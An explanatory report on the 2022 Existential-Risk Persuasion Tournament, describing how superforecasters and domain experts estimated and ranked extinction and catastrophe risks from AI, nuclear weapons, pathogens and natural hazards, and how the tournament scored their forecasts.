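# How the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament Ranked AI, Nuclear and Biological Extinction Risk

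## What the tournament was, and how earlier estimates ranked the risks

In the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 people estimated how likely artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural hazards were to kill a tenth of humanity or nearly all of it. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and how to improve it, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-run predictions, gave the lowest estimates of any group, but they still ranked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction by 2100. Their median (middle) estimate for AI was 0.38%, about five times their median for nuclear weapons, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute.

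The other participants were experts on one or another of the risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the organisers describe both groups as having a distinctive claim to knowledge about humanity's future: the experts through their fields, the superforecasters through their scores. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar's post has the two figures the other way round, but it also lists AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the 89 must be theirs.)

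The term "superforecaster" comes from forecasting tournaments on world events that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his team found that a small share of their volunteers stayed well ahead of the rest, and called them superforecasters. Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, helped FRI recruit them in 2022. Their record is mainly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolve within about two years. The 2022 tournament's main questions ran to 2100, and Hadshar notes that there is little evidence on whether their skill extends to forecasts that far ahead, or to technical subjects like AI.

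### Catastrophe and extinction

For the tournament, FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of living humans within five years, and extinction as the end of the species or a fall in the world population below 5,000. The extinction question sets only a date by which the fall must have happened, so a slow decline would count.

With about 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe would require 800 million deaths. Nothing in modern history has come close. The Second World War killed roughly 60 million people, and the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world population, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh's review *Extinction of the human species* (2025). Extinction is far more extreme, with fewer than 5,000 survivors, or fewer than one person in 1.6 million. A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave 8 million people, 1,600 times that limit.

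Nuclear war shows how far apart the two thresholds are. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a model by Xia and colleagues in which a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, chiefly because smoke in the upper atmosphere dims the sun and harvests fail. Another modelling team, Reisner and colleagues, expects less soot and milder effects. Even in Xia's model, nearly 3 billion people survive. The death toll would be about six times the catastrophe threshold, but the number of survivors would be more than half a million times the extinction threshold. One of the tournament's teams estimated that about ten thousand people live in uncontacted tribes, which depend least on the rest of the world, and that group alone is twice the extinction threshold.

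So a hazard can rank high on one list and low on the other. The risk of catastrophe depends mostly on how likely the hazard is to strike on a large scale. For extinction, the hazard must also reach even the most isolated people or make the planet unlivable for everyone.

### What a ranking is

A ranking shows the order of a set of estimates but not their size. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which proposed this kind of tournament three months before the XPT began, distinguishes three kinds of scale in a footnote. On an ordinal scale, people can agree that x is greater than y and y greater than z. An interval scale also lets them compare the gaps, but only a ratio scale lets them say how many times greater one value is than another. The claim that AI is five times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity therefore needs a ratio scale, while much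 weaker numbers can support the claim that AI ranks first, because it is only ordinal.

Some errors cancel when forecasters rank risks. If a forecaster overstates every risk tenfold, the estimates are wrong but their order is still right. Errors of this sort seem to be common in the field. FRI found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that forecasters differ partly in their general level of worry. Comparing their rankings instead of their estimates removes that difference.

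An error that affects only one hazard can change the ranking, and the evidence is much better for some hazards than for others. It is fairly good for natural hazards, which usually rank lowest. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre wide and put the chance of such an impact in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. He also cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000, or about 0.01% over a century. Baum, whom he also cites, cautions that this long record does not reflect the fragilities of modern civilisation. There is no comparable record for AI and very little for engineered pathogens, so a mistake about either could move it several places in the ranking.

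### The order before 2022

A ranking needs the same person or group to judge several hazards by the same standard, because an AI estimate from one author and a nuclear estimate from another may refer to different outcomes and dates. Michael Aird (2020) collected the published estimates in a public database. Most of its entries cover a single hazard or the total risk, but two sources covered most of the hazards.

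The older source is a survey on the chance of various disasters before 2100, which the organisers handed out at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the medians. The later source is *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave his own estimates for the next hundred years.

| Hazard | Sandberg and Bostrom: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
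|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 2% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards | no figure | 0.01% |
| All risks together | 19% | about 17% (1 in 6) |

Both columns rank the risks in the same order, with AI first, but any such ranking depends on which hazards its maker thought to include. In 2008, AI tied for first with weapons made using molecular nanotechnology (machines that would build things molecule by molecule), which the conference participants also put at 5%. Twelve years later, Ord grouped nanotechnology with several other dangers under a heading he put at 2%. He put unforeseen risks of human origin at 3.3%, the same as engineered pathogens.

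The two columns also measure different things. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction but also a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a permanent dystopia. A world in which people live on under the rule of AI systems would count in full for Ord but would not count as extinction in the tournament. His period is also some twenty years longer. The wider definition probably raises the figure for AI more than the one for asteroids, so it may explain part of AI's long lead in his list. However, Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) points out that Ord never states exactly what "unaligned artificial intelligence" covers. If he left out the deliberate misuse of AI, for instance, his total for AI would be higher than 10%.

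Ord warns that his figures show the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk from AI could therefore be as low as 3.3% and the risk from engineered pathogens as high as 10%, which would reverse their order. Within the same margins, nuclear war would still rank below AI, because its highest figure would be 0.3%, about a tenth of AI's lowest. Aird thinks these margins are too narrow. He writes that for questions like these, uncertainty of whole orders of magnitude may be appropriate even after years of research.

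Ord's numbers are one author's judgment, formed while he was writing a book on the subject. The Oxford numbers come from an informal questionnaire, and Sandberg and Bostrom tell readers to take them with a grain of salt. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and expected familiar biases to affect the rest. People who chose to attend a conference on global catastrophe were also unlikely to be representative of any wider group. The two sources also support each other less than the table suggests. Aird warns that the estimates in his database are unlikely to be very independent, since many of the estimators had probably read and talked to one another. Ord worked at the Oxford institute that published the survey.

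Respondents to Sandberg and Bostrom's survey ranked AI above nuclear war for extinction but below it for smaller death tolls. Their median estimates for at least a million deaths were 30% for nuclear war and 10% for AI. For at least a billion deaths, the medians were 10% for nuclear war and 5% for AI. A billion people was about 15% of the world population at the time, which is close to the tournament's threshold for catastrophe. For extinction, the medians were 1% for nuclear war and 5% for AI. The AI figure was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, perhaps because respondents thought an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. The superforecasters of 2022 also put nuclear weapons ahead for catastrophe and AI ahead for extinction, but at far lower probabilities.

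Outside these two sources, AI usually ranked first too, even among sceptics. In a 2020 critique of *The Precipice*, James Fodor gave his own estimates, which he asked readers not to take very seriously. Aird's database lists them as 0.05% for AI and 0.0002% for engineered pandemics. Hadshar gives his AI estimate as 0.0005%, probably because of a unit error, since 0.05% is 0.0005 when written as a plain probability. Either figure puts AI above pandemics.

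Earlier estimates agreed much less on which risk came second. Pamlin and Armstrong, in a 2015 report that Aird also lists, ranked nuclear war above synthetic biology, putting them at 0.005% and 0.0001%, and put AI anywhere from zero to 10%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that biological warfare and terrorism carried a yearly chance of existential catastrophe of 0.00019%, or about 0.02% over a century. That is less than a hundredth of Ord's figure for engineered pandemics, and also below his figure for nuclear war. Ord wrote his book before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the tournament opened four months after it. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the invasion and a possible new arms race had raised the risk of nuclear war.

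### What a tournament could add

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wanted to address a weakness of the tournaments that had produced the superforecasters. Those tournaments worked because forecasts could be checked against events within months. A forecast about 2100 cannot be checked in time to be useful, and the questions that resolve quickly may have little bearing on human extinction. The three proposed combining both kinds of question. Forecasters would predict short-run events that might serve as early warnings, and on the distant questions they would be rewarded for predicting what other careful forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. To the objection that the accuracy of long-range forecasts falls to chance, they replied that forecasters who can see only one to five years ahead would still be valuable, provided they revised their forecasts quickly and somebody acted on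 those forecasts.

The XPT adopted much of this plan. It had more judges than Ord's table or the Oxford questionnaire, and they were of two kinds. It gave them four months, whereas the conference participants had filled in a form. Every participant worked from the same dates and definitions of harm. The tournament offered money for accuracy and for explanations that helped others forecast better, so the numbers came with written arguments that outsiders can check. FRI also wanted many forecasts with different end dates, so that it could find out over the coming decades whether the people who were right about 2024 were also right about 2030 and 2050.

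The organizers also hoped participants would persuade one another, as the tournament's name implies. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the results, describes the reasoning that experts on the hazards and skilled forecasters, brought together and paid for accuracy, should converge on good forecasts. If the two sides disagreed only because each knew things the other did not, months of argument ought to have closed most of the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

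## How the forecasts were collected, June to October 2022

Philip Tetlock's research team began looking for participants in the spring of 2022, when the project had a different name. On the sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the team told applicants that they would compete on the accuracy of their forecasts and the persuasiveness of their supporting arguments. The organisers asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on participants' engagement and accuracy.

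### Who took part

Some of the tournament's superforecasters had received that label in a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, and the others had finished near the top of later tournaments run by Good Judgment Inc. Bridget Williams describes these criteria in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, her write-up of the biological results with FRI.

Experts on human extinction have no such scores, so FRI had to decide who counted as one. It wrote to organisations that work on existential risk, university departments, and university and company research labs, and it advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people replied. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by their publications and work history. When they disagreed, a third person decided after a group discussion. FRI then offered places to the applicants with the most expertise.

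The 80 experts fell into five groups. The same person could be a domain expert on one question and a non-domain expert on the next:

| Group | Number | Role on AI questions | Role on nuclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 32 | domain | non-domain |
| Nuclear experts | 12 | non-domain | domain |
| Biorisk experts | 12 | non-domain | non-domain |
| Climate experts | 9 | non-domain | non-domain |
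| General x-risk experts | 15 | general | general |

The groups add up to 80, though other counts differ by one or two, perhaps because a few people belonged to more than one field. For example, Williams lists 14 experts on biological risk ("biorisk"), and 13 nuclear experts answered the main nuclear questions.

AI specialists were by far the largest group, making up 40% of all experts and about 60% (32 of 53) of the non-domain experts on nuclear weapons. The non-domain median on nuclear war therefore largely reflects their views, and the median across all experts leans towards them on every hazard.

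The experts also varied widely in experience. Eight of Williams's 14 biorisk experts were graduate students, four were policy researchers, two were medical doctors and one was a professor, with some holding more than one role. Six worked on health security, but only one worked on synthetic biology and one on bioengineering, the fields most relevant to whether someone could build a deadly pathogen. FRI had recruited partly through organisations concerned with existential risk, and Williams warns against treating the group as representative of the profession.

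According to FRI, the AI group included well-published researchers from leading university and company labs. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose recollections Astral Codex Ten quotes, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also writes that he was aware of only a small fraction of the 169 participants, so he may not have met the researchers.

Alongside the tournament, FRI surveyed about 480 college graduates on some of the same questions. They took no part in the debate.

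### The questions

The organisers wrote 59 questions on topics including malaria deaths, the cost of training AI models and human extinction. McCluskey recalls that they assigned each person at least 15 and encouraged everyone to look at more. He thought this spread the arguments too thinly, and would have preferred to focus on a few points that decide the question of AI risk, such as how suddenly machines might go from human to superhuman ability.

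The number of forecasts also varied widely by question. The Forecasting Research Institute's post on the nuclear results lists extinction forecasts from 88 superforecasters and 71 experts. Only 37 superforecasters and 21 experts, including four nuclear specialists, estimated the chance that a single use of a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people. The extinction forecasts used in the ranking therefore come from far more people than many of the short-run forecasts do.

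For nuclear extinction, FRI asked how likely it was that "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons" would cause extinction by its definition. The catastrophe question took the same form, and the 10% referred to the people alive at the start of the five-year period. Participants gave separate answers to each question for the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. FRI used the same thresholds and dates to ask about extinction and catastrophe caused by AI.

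The three forecast periods overlap. A forecast for 2100 covers the whole period from 2022, so it can never be lower than the same person's forecast for 2050. The difference between the two is the risk that person assigns to 2051–2100. Someone who gives 1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, for instance, puts 2 percentage points on those years.

FRI avoided the phrase "nuclear war" because forecasters might have argued about which attacks amount to a war. The word "incidents" also covers a terrorist's bomb. FRI excluded reactor accidents, dirty bombs, weapons tests and accidental detonations, which its experts did not consider plausible causes of catastrophe. It distinguished an accidental detonation from a deliberate launch in response to a false alarm, the danger many forecasters had in mind when they wrote about Cold War close calls.

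Every answer was an unconditional estimate. Williams names this as a limitation, because each forecaster had to guess which policies governments would adopt and include that guess in the estimate. Two people who agree on how dangerous a technology is can give very different forecasts if one expects strict regulation and the other expects none, so a low forecast may reflect confidence in the government response as much as doubt about the hazard.

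The list of questions also limited the ranking. FRI recruited nine climate experts and asked how much the planet would warm, but it asked for the chance of extinction from only three human-made hazards, which were AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens. The ranking therefore could not include man-made climate change. The hazards also overlapped. Williams suggests that some experts may have been thinking of an AI that deliberately releases a pathogen, which none of the more detailed biological questions clearly covered. A forecaster who feared that outcome could reasonably have counted it under AI, pathogens or both.

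### Four stages of forecasting

FRI divided the tournament into four stages, and participants could revise their forecasts as they went. In the first stage they worked alone. They read the definitions and background material, entered their probabilities and, with FRI's encouragement, wrote down their reasons. The organisers had also promised them a training module that had improved forecasters' accuracy in a randomised trial.

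The forecasters received material on AI risk that included seven earlier estimates, among them Ord's 1 in 10. Four of the seven were 5%, and the lowest was 0.05%. Forecasters new to the subject could therefore see what a typical answer was.

One participant commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results that they had recorded spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single pandemic question. At that pace, 15 questions would take 22.5 hours, or seven and a half weeks at the three hours a week the organisers had asked for.

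In the second stage, participants joined teams and had to take part in an online forum. Superforecasters and experts were at first on separate teams. The commenter with the 90-minute note remembers a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames. All discussion was in writing, and participants didn't have to be online at the same time. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then the commenter had forgotten most of the subject and had to rely on notes.

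Superforecasters and experts then debated each other in the third stage. Participants no longer had to post on the forum, and one recalls that they had already been taking part for months. Karger and colleagues put the discussion at four months in their 2025 paper, while McCluskey remembers nearly three months of persuasion, perhaps because he left out the weeks when everyone worked alone. He thought the discussion became far less productive after the first couple of weeks.

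In the fourth and final stage, participants settled their forecasts after seeing other people's numbers and arguments. FRI stopped accepting changes on October 31, 2022, and the tournament's published medians come from this stage.

Each team also agreed on a team forecast and combined its members' reasons into a shared wiki page. On that page, the team gave the strongest argument for its median forecast, the case for lower and higher forecasts that it found plausible, and the main points of disagreement and uncertainty. FRI's staff later searched these pages for the arguments that came up most often or seemed most important. Members contributed very unevenly, so the reasons of people who wrote little may be missing.

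Participants kept their own forecasts alongside the team forecast. FRI's published medians come from the individual forecasts, so a participant could help write a team's case and still disagree with its number. About a fifth of the superforecasters and half of the experts dropped out before the tournament ended, but the final nuclear figures include answers from nearly all the superforecasters and most of the experts. FRI presumably kept the last forecasts of people who had left, in which case some of the "final" numbers date from before the later debates.

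### Paying for accuracy and for arguments

A tournament can use a simple rule to pay forecasters for accuracy on questions that will be settled within a few years. A common one is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 20% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.36.

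The rule rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q. The score she should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She cannot change the first term on the right. The second term reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

This scheme does not work for human extinction by 2100. A forecaster who correctly predicted extinction could not collect the money, and the organisers would learn very little from survival. If humanity is still here in 2100, a forecaster who said 3% scores 0.0009 and one who said 0.4% scores 0.000016. Their forecasts differ more than sevenfold, but their scores differ by less than 0.001. As Astral Codex Ten points out, it is hardly worth refining an answer for so small a reward.

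FRI therefore offered most of the money for other tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten, participants could earn it by persuading other participants, correctly guessing what others would forecast, and predicting possible steps toward disaster, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange.

Paying people for persuasion risked rewarding skilled debaters who talked others into mistakes. FRI said it aimed to reward rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organisers could eventually check this for questions about 2024, but for questions about 2100 they will have only the judgment of other forecasters to rely on for decades. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues had suggested testing forecasters on such judgments, including how insightful other people would find an explanation.

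FRI paid bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other people's forecasts. It wanted to find out whether these two skills are early signs of a reliable long-range forecaster, which nobody knew in 2022.

### Reciprocal scoring

FRI paid forecasters on the long-run questions by reciprocal scoring, which compares their forecasts with other people's forecasts because the actual outcomes are not yet known. The following invented example uses squared differences, one simple way to score forecasts.

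1. Maria, a participant, gives her own probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. She says 2%.
2. She also predicts the median forecast of each group. She expects 1% from the superforecasters and 4% from the experts.
3. The organisers collect everyone's forecasts and work out the real medians. In this example they are 0.5% for the superforecasters and 5% for the experts.
4. They compare her predictions with these medians. She missed by 0.5 percentage points on the superforecasters and by 1 point on the experts. The squares are 0.25 and 1, so her score is 1.25, and lower is better.

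Tom, another invented participant, forecasts 5% himself and predicts medians of 4% and 5%. He is exactly right about the experts but misses the superforecasters by 3.5 points, for a score of 12.25. Maria beats him easily, and her own forecast of 2% does not affect her score.

Rewarding forecasters for guessing other people's opinions is meant to lead them towards the truth. The reasoning assumes two panels of skilled forecasters, each of which earns money by predicting the other's answer and knows that the other has the same task. Because the panels cannot communicate, they cannot agree on an arbitrary number. The best guess at what a careful group will conclude is usually whatever the evidence supports, so each panel has to study the question itself. In a randomised experiment, forecasters working under this method were about as accurate as forecasters working under the Brier score. However,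 an experiment can show this only on questions that already have answers, and applying the result to human extinction by 2100 is a large extrapolation.

The tournament also departed from the ideal conditions. Its two groups communicated, since the later stages were meant for superforecasters and experts to exchange forecasts and arguments. The seven earlier estimates in the AI material gave everyone the same hint about what the others might forecast. If both groups had leaned towards a familiar number, a participant could have scored well by predicting it, whether or not it was sound.

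Participants also predicted each group's median separately, so someone who thought the experts were alarmists could predict a high median for them, collect the reward and keep a very low forecast of their own. The reward gave participants a reason to understand the other side, but no direct reason to move towards it. The ranking uses the personal forecasts, and for those FRI relied largely on people with good records giving their honest opinions. Astral Codex Ten accepts this, arguing that at some point one has to trust reasonable people to be honest when they have no incentive either way.

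With squared gaps, Maria loses four times as much for her error on the experts (4% against 5%) as for her error on the superforecasters (1% against 0.5%), although the second error is proportionally larger. Below 1%, where most of the superforecasters' extinction estimates lie, a forecaster can be wrong by a factor of ten and lose almost nothing. A rule that compared ratios would penalize such errors more evenly.

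FRI also used the scores to identify the participants who understood the others best. Those participants gave lower estimates of every risk.

### Why pathogens were handled differently

Teams did not debate the chance that a pathogen would cause a catastrophe or human extinction, because FRI was worried about information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. To argue seriously for a high forecast, a team would have had to explain in its wiki how a disease could kill a tenth of humanity, and that explanation might have helped someone who wanted to cause such an outbreak.

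FRI moved the questions about pathogens into two private surveys, one before the tournament and one after. It asked about engineered and natural pathogens separately, with the same thresholds for catastrophe and extinction as for the other hazards. Participants gave their forecasts without written reasons.

The tournament's open debate included 14 questions on biology, three compulsory and 11 optional. Participants forecast whether a pathogen would kill more than 1% of the world population within five years, and whether states or other groups would use biological weapons to kill at least 1,000 or 100,000 people. They also forecast escapes from laboratories. The cause of an outbreak may never become clear, as with Covid, so FRI planned to have a panel of experts judge each outbreak that killed at least 1,000 people. If the panel thought there was a 30% chance that the pathogen had come from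 a laboratory, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of an escape.

The teams wrote reasons for their forecasts about epidemics and weapons, but for extinction itself there is only the number.

The second survey, which FRI calls the postmortem survey, also contained questions on how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Participants answered it in the months after the tournament, later than their final forecasts on AI and nuclear weapons, and fewer of them answered. All 89 superforecasters and 14 biorisk experts had completed the first survey. Only 73 superforecasters and seven biorisk experts completed the second, which supplied the pathogen figures that FRI sets beside those for AI and nuclear weapons. (One table in Williams's post gives 77 superforecasters.)

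Williams checked whether these departures explained the changes between the two surveys and found that they did not, since the same changes appeared among the people who answered both. The small number of answers still matters for the size of the estimate. The median of seven answers is the fourth-highest, so the biorisk experts' figure for engineered pathogens is one person's answer, as is their figure for natural ones.

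## The final ranking of October 2022, group by group

At the end of the tournament, the superforecasters ranked AI as the greatest extinction risk and nuclear weapons as the greatest catastrophic risk. Experts judging the risks in their own fields ranked AI first for both. The table gives the median forecasts for the period to the end of 2100.

| Risk | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Domain experts: catastrophe | Domain experts: extinction | Who the domain experts were |
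|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% | 30 AI experts (29 for extinction) |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 8% | 0.55% | 13 nuclear experts |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3% | 1% | 7 biorisk experts |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.85% | 0.01% | 7 biorisk experts |
| Natural hazards | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.09% | no figure | no group of their own |

The figures for superforecasters and AI experts come from Hadshar, those for nuclear experts from the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) post on nuclear risk, and those for biorisk experts from Williams. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) also gives these extinction figures for AI and nuclear weapons. FRI asked separately about the total risk from all causes. Superforecasters put the total risk of extinction at 1%, and domain experts put it at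 6%.

The least reliable cell is the experts' 0.09% for natural hazards. None of FRI's five expert groups specialised in asteroids or volcanoes, and Hadshar lists only the superforecasters' answers. That figure comes from a 2023 blog post, *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?*, which also gives the experts' total risk of catastrophe as 28.95%, while FRI reported 20%. Natural hazards would still rank last for catastrophe even if the true figure were several times higher.

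The superforecasters rated AI five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, and nuclear weapons seven times as likely as engineered pathogens. Natural hazards ranked fourth and natural pathogens last. For catastrophe, they rated nuclear weapons almost twice as likely a cause as AI, because they thought a nuclear war was far more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to kill everyone. Natural pathogens rose from last place to third.

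Superforecasters ranked engineered pathogens well above natural ones only for extinction, which they thought engineered pathogens were more than five times as likely to cause. They gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and 3.63% for a natural one. At the 10% threshold natural pathogens led, by 1% to 0.8%. These two gaps are too small to mean much, and the 1% question belonged to the open tournament while the 10% and extinction questions came from the postmortem survey. Biorisk experts ranked engineered pathogens first at all three levels, giving them 10.25% against 8.14% at the 1% threshold, 3% against 0.85% at the 10% threshold, and 1% against 0.01% for extinction.

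Domain experts ranked engineered pathogens above nuclear weapons as an extinction risk. Only the superforecasters put every other risk below nuclear weapons, though Mandel attributes that ranking to forecasters in general.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points. On extinction, the gap was 2.62 points for AI, 0.99 for engineered pathogens and 0.48 for nuclear weapons. Mandel points out that the gap on AI is wide mostly because both groups gave AI the highest estimates. In relative terms, the experts' extinction estimate was 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI, 7.4 times for nuclear weapons and 100 times for engineered pathogens.

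The experts' estimates for AI and nuclear weapons were therefore higher than the superforecasters' by about the same factor, and both groups put the risk from AI at roughly five times the risk from nuclear weapons. Their rankings differed only in the position of engineered pathogens.

### How the order changes with the date

FRI asked about AI, nuclear weapons and natural hazards for three dates. This comparison omits the pathogen questions in the postmortem survey because they have published medians only for 2100.

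| Extinction by the end of | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (superforecasters) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons (superforecasters) | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Natural hazards (superforecasters) | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| AI (AI experts) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons (nuclear experts) | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters' median probability of AI causing extinction by 2030 was one in a million. They thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely to cause extinction by then, and asteroids and supervolcanoes four times as likely, so AI ranked last of the three. For 2050 they put the AI risk at three times the nuclear risk, and for 2100 at five times. The experts put both risks at 0.02% for 2030, and the AI risk at nine times the nuclear risk for 2050.

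FRI did not ask about any year between 2030 and 2050, so the superforecasters' numbers do not show when they expected AI to overtake nuclear weapons. It would have happened during 2031 if both forecasts rose in a straight line between those dates, or around 2044 if each grew by a constant percentage a year.

Because the forecasts are cumulative, subtracting each one from the next and dividing by the number of years gives a rough average for each period. The superforecasters' answers work out as follows, in chances per million per year:

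| Extinction risk per year, per million | To the end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.1 | 15 | 70 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.2 | 4.5 | 13 |
| Natural hazards | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

These numbers are approximate because they are differences between medians, and the median forecaster may differ between 2050 and 2100. Still, the risk from natural hazards is about the same every year, as one would expect. The yearly risk from nuclear weapons grows roughly tenfold over the century, and the yearly risk from AI grows several hundredfold. Superforecasters placed more than 90% of this century's AI extinction risk, 0.35 of 0.38 percentage points, after 2050.

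The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first for catastrophe at every date, but the ratio between their nuclear and AI estimates shrank. For 2030 they put nuclear weapons at 0.5% and AI at 0.01%, a ratio of fifty to one. The figures were 1.83% and 0.73% for 2050, and 4% and 2.13% for 2100. The gap in percentage points still widened between 2050 and 2100, as the nuclear estimate rose by 2.17 points and the AI estimate by 1.4.

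The specialists expected AI to overtake nuclear weapons as a catastrophic risk. Nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, 3.4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100. AI experts gave AI 0.35%, 5% and 12% for the same dates.

The tournament's top-ranked risk depended on the date as well as the death toll. Superforecasters put AI first for extinction by 2050 and by 2100, and nuclear weapons first in the other four cases.

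### The experts behind each row

The domain-expert columns combine answers from different groups of experts. For extinction, 29 AI experts supplied the AI figure, 13 nuclear experts the nuclear figure, and seven biorisk experts both pathogen figures. Apart from a few who may have belonged to more than one field, these experts were not comparing risks across fields, so the columns' ranking may not match any expert's own.

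A column that takes each expert's answer only on their own subject can produce a ranking that none of them believes. Suppose a nuclear expert puts the risk of extinction by nuclear weapons at 0.5% and by pathogens at 0.1%, while a biorisk expert, who worries more about everything, puts them at 3% and 1%. Both think nuclear weapons are the greater danger, but the column would show nuclear weapons at 0.5% and pathogens at 1%.

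The tournament's data make this a real possibility. FRI found that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. The biorisk group was also probably a worried one. When a reader of Williams's post asked whether the recruiting had favoured people who fear extinction, FRI's team replied that it expected its biorisk experts to be more concerned about catastrophic risks than attendees of a global health security conference would be.

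FRI's own statements about biological risk conflict. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams writes that every group thought biorisk the least likely of the three human-made risks to cause either a catastrophe or extinction. The groups she names are superforecasters, all experts combined, domain experts, non-domain experts and general x-risk experts.

The domain experts' figures are consistent with her view for catastrophe but not for extinction. For catastrophe, engineered and natural pathogens total 3.85%, compared with 8% for nuclear weapons and 12% for AI. For extinction, the biorisk experts put the two kinds of pathogen at a combined 1.01%, while the nuclear experts put nuclear weapons at 0.55%.

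Settling the order requires forecasts from groups that judged all the risks. The superforecasters are the clearest case because they were the same people throughout, apart from those who skipped the final postmortem survey. They put pathogens at 0.012% in total, about a sixth of their figure for nuclear weapons. Their median for AI was 0.38%. Among those who answered the postmortem survey it was only 0.225%, but that is still almost twenty times the pathogen figure, so the dropouts do not change AI's position.

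The general x-risk experts also judged every risk. Their median for extinction by nuclear weapons was 0.7%, higher than the nuclear experts' median, and according to Williams they put pathogens lower.

The non-domain experts on nuclear weapons and on pathogens were mostly the same people. FRI recruited 53 for each risk, and 41 people, the AI and climate experts, were in both groups. The 44 who answered the nuclear question put extinction by nuclear weapons at 0.19%. If the non-domain experts put extinction by pathogens lower still, as Williams reports, then the seven biorisk experts' estimate of 1.01% was more than five times as high as that of experts from other fields.

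Williams's post gives no pathogen figures for the non-domain and general experts, so their ranking of the risks rests on her statement, which is wrong about the domain experts. Even so, the evidence favours nuclear weapons for second place. Pathogens come second only when the answers of seven biorisk specialists are compared with those of 13 nuclear specialists. The biorisk specialists' median was 1%, and with seven people, one or two different answers could have reversed the order. The best test would be how the biorisk experts rated nuclear war, but FRI's published medians combine their answers with those of the other non-domain experts, most of whom worked on AI.

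AI's first place is much more secure. Mandel reports that experts in other fields, who had less reason than AI experts to overrate the subject, put extinction by AI at 2%. That is nearly three times the highest nuclear figure from any expert group, the general experts' 0.7%. AI experts made up about 60% of the non-domain experts on nuclear weapons, so their own estimate of nuclear extinction was probably close to that group's 0.19%. If so, their 3% for AI would make it about sixteen times as likely as nuclear weapons to end humanity, instead of the five times that the domain-expert column suggests.

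The nuclear figures also show that specialists do not always give the highest estimates. Nuclear experts and experts from other fields both put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%, and for 2030 the other experts' estimate was slightly higher, at 1.4% against 1%. The two groups differed mainly on extinction, where the nuclear experts' estimate was almost three times as high. Their greater pessimism about extinction therefore had little to do with how likely they thought a catastrophic war was.

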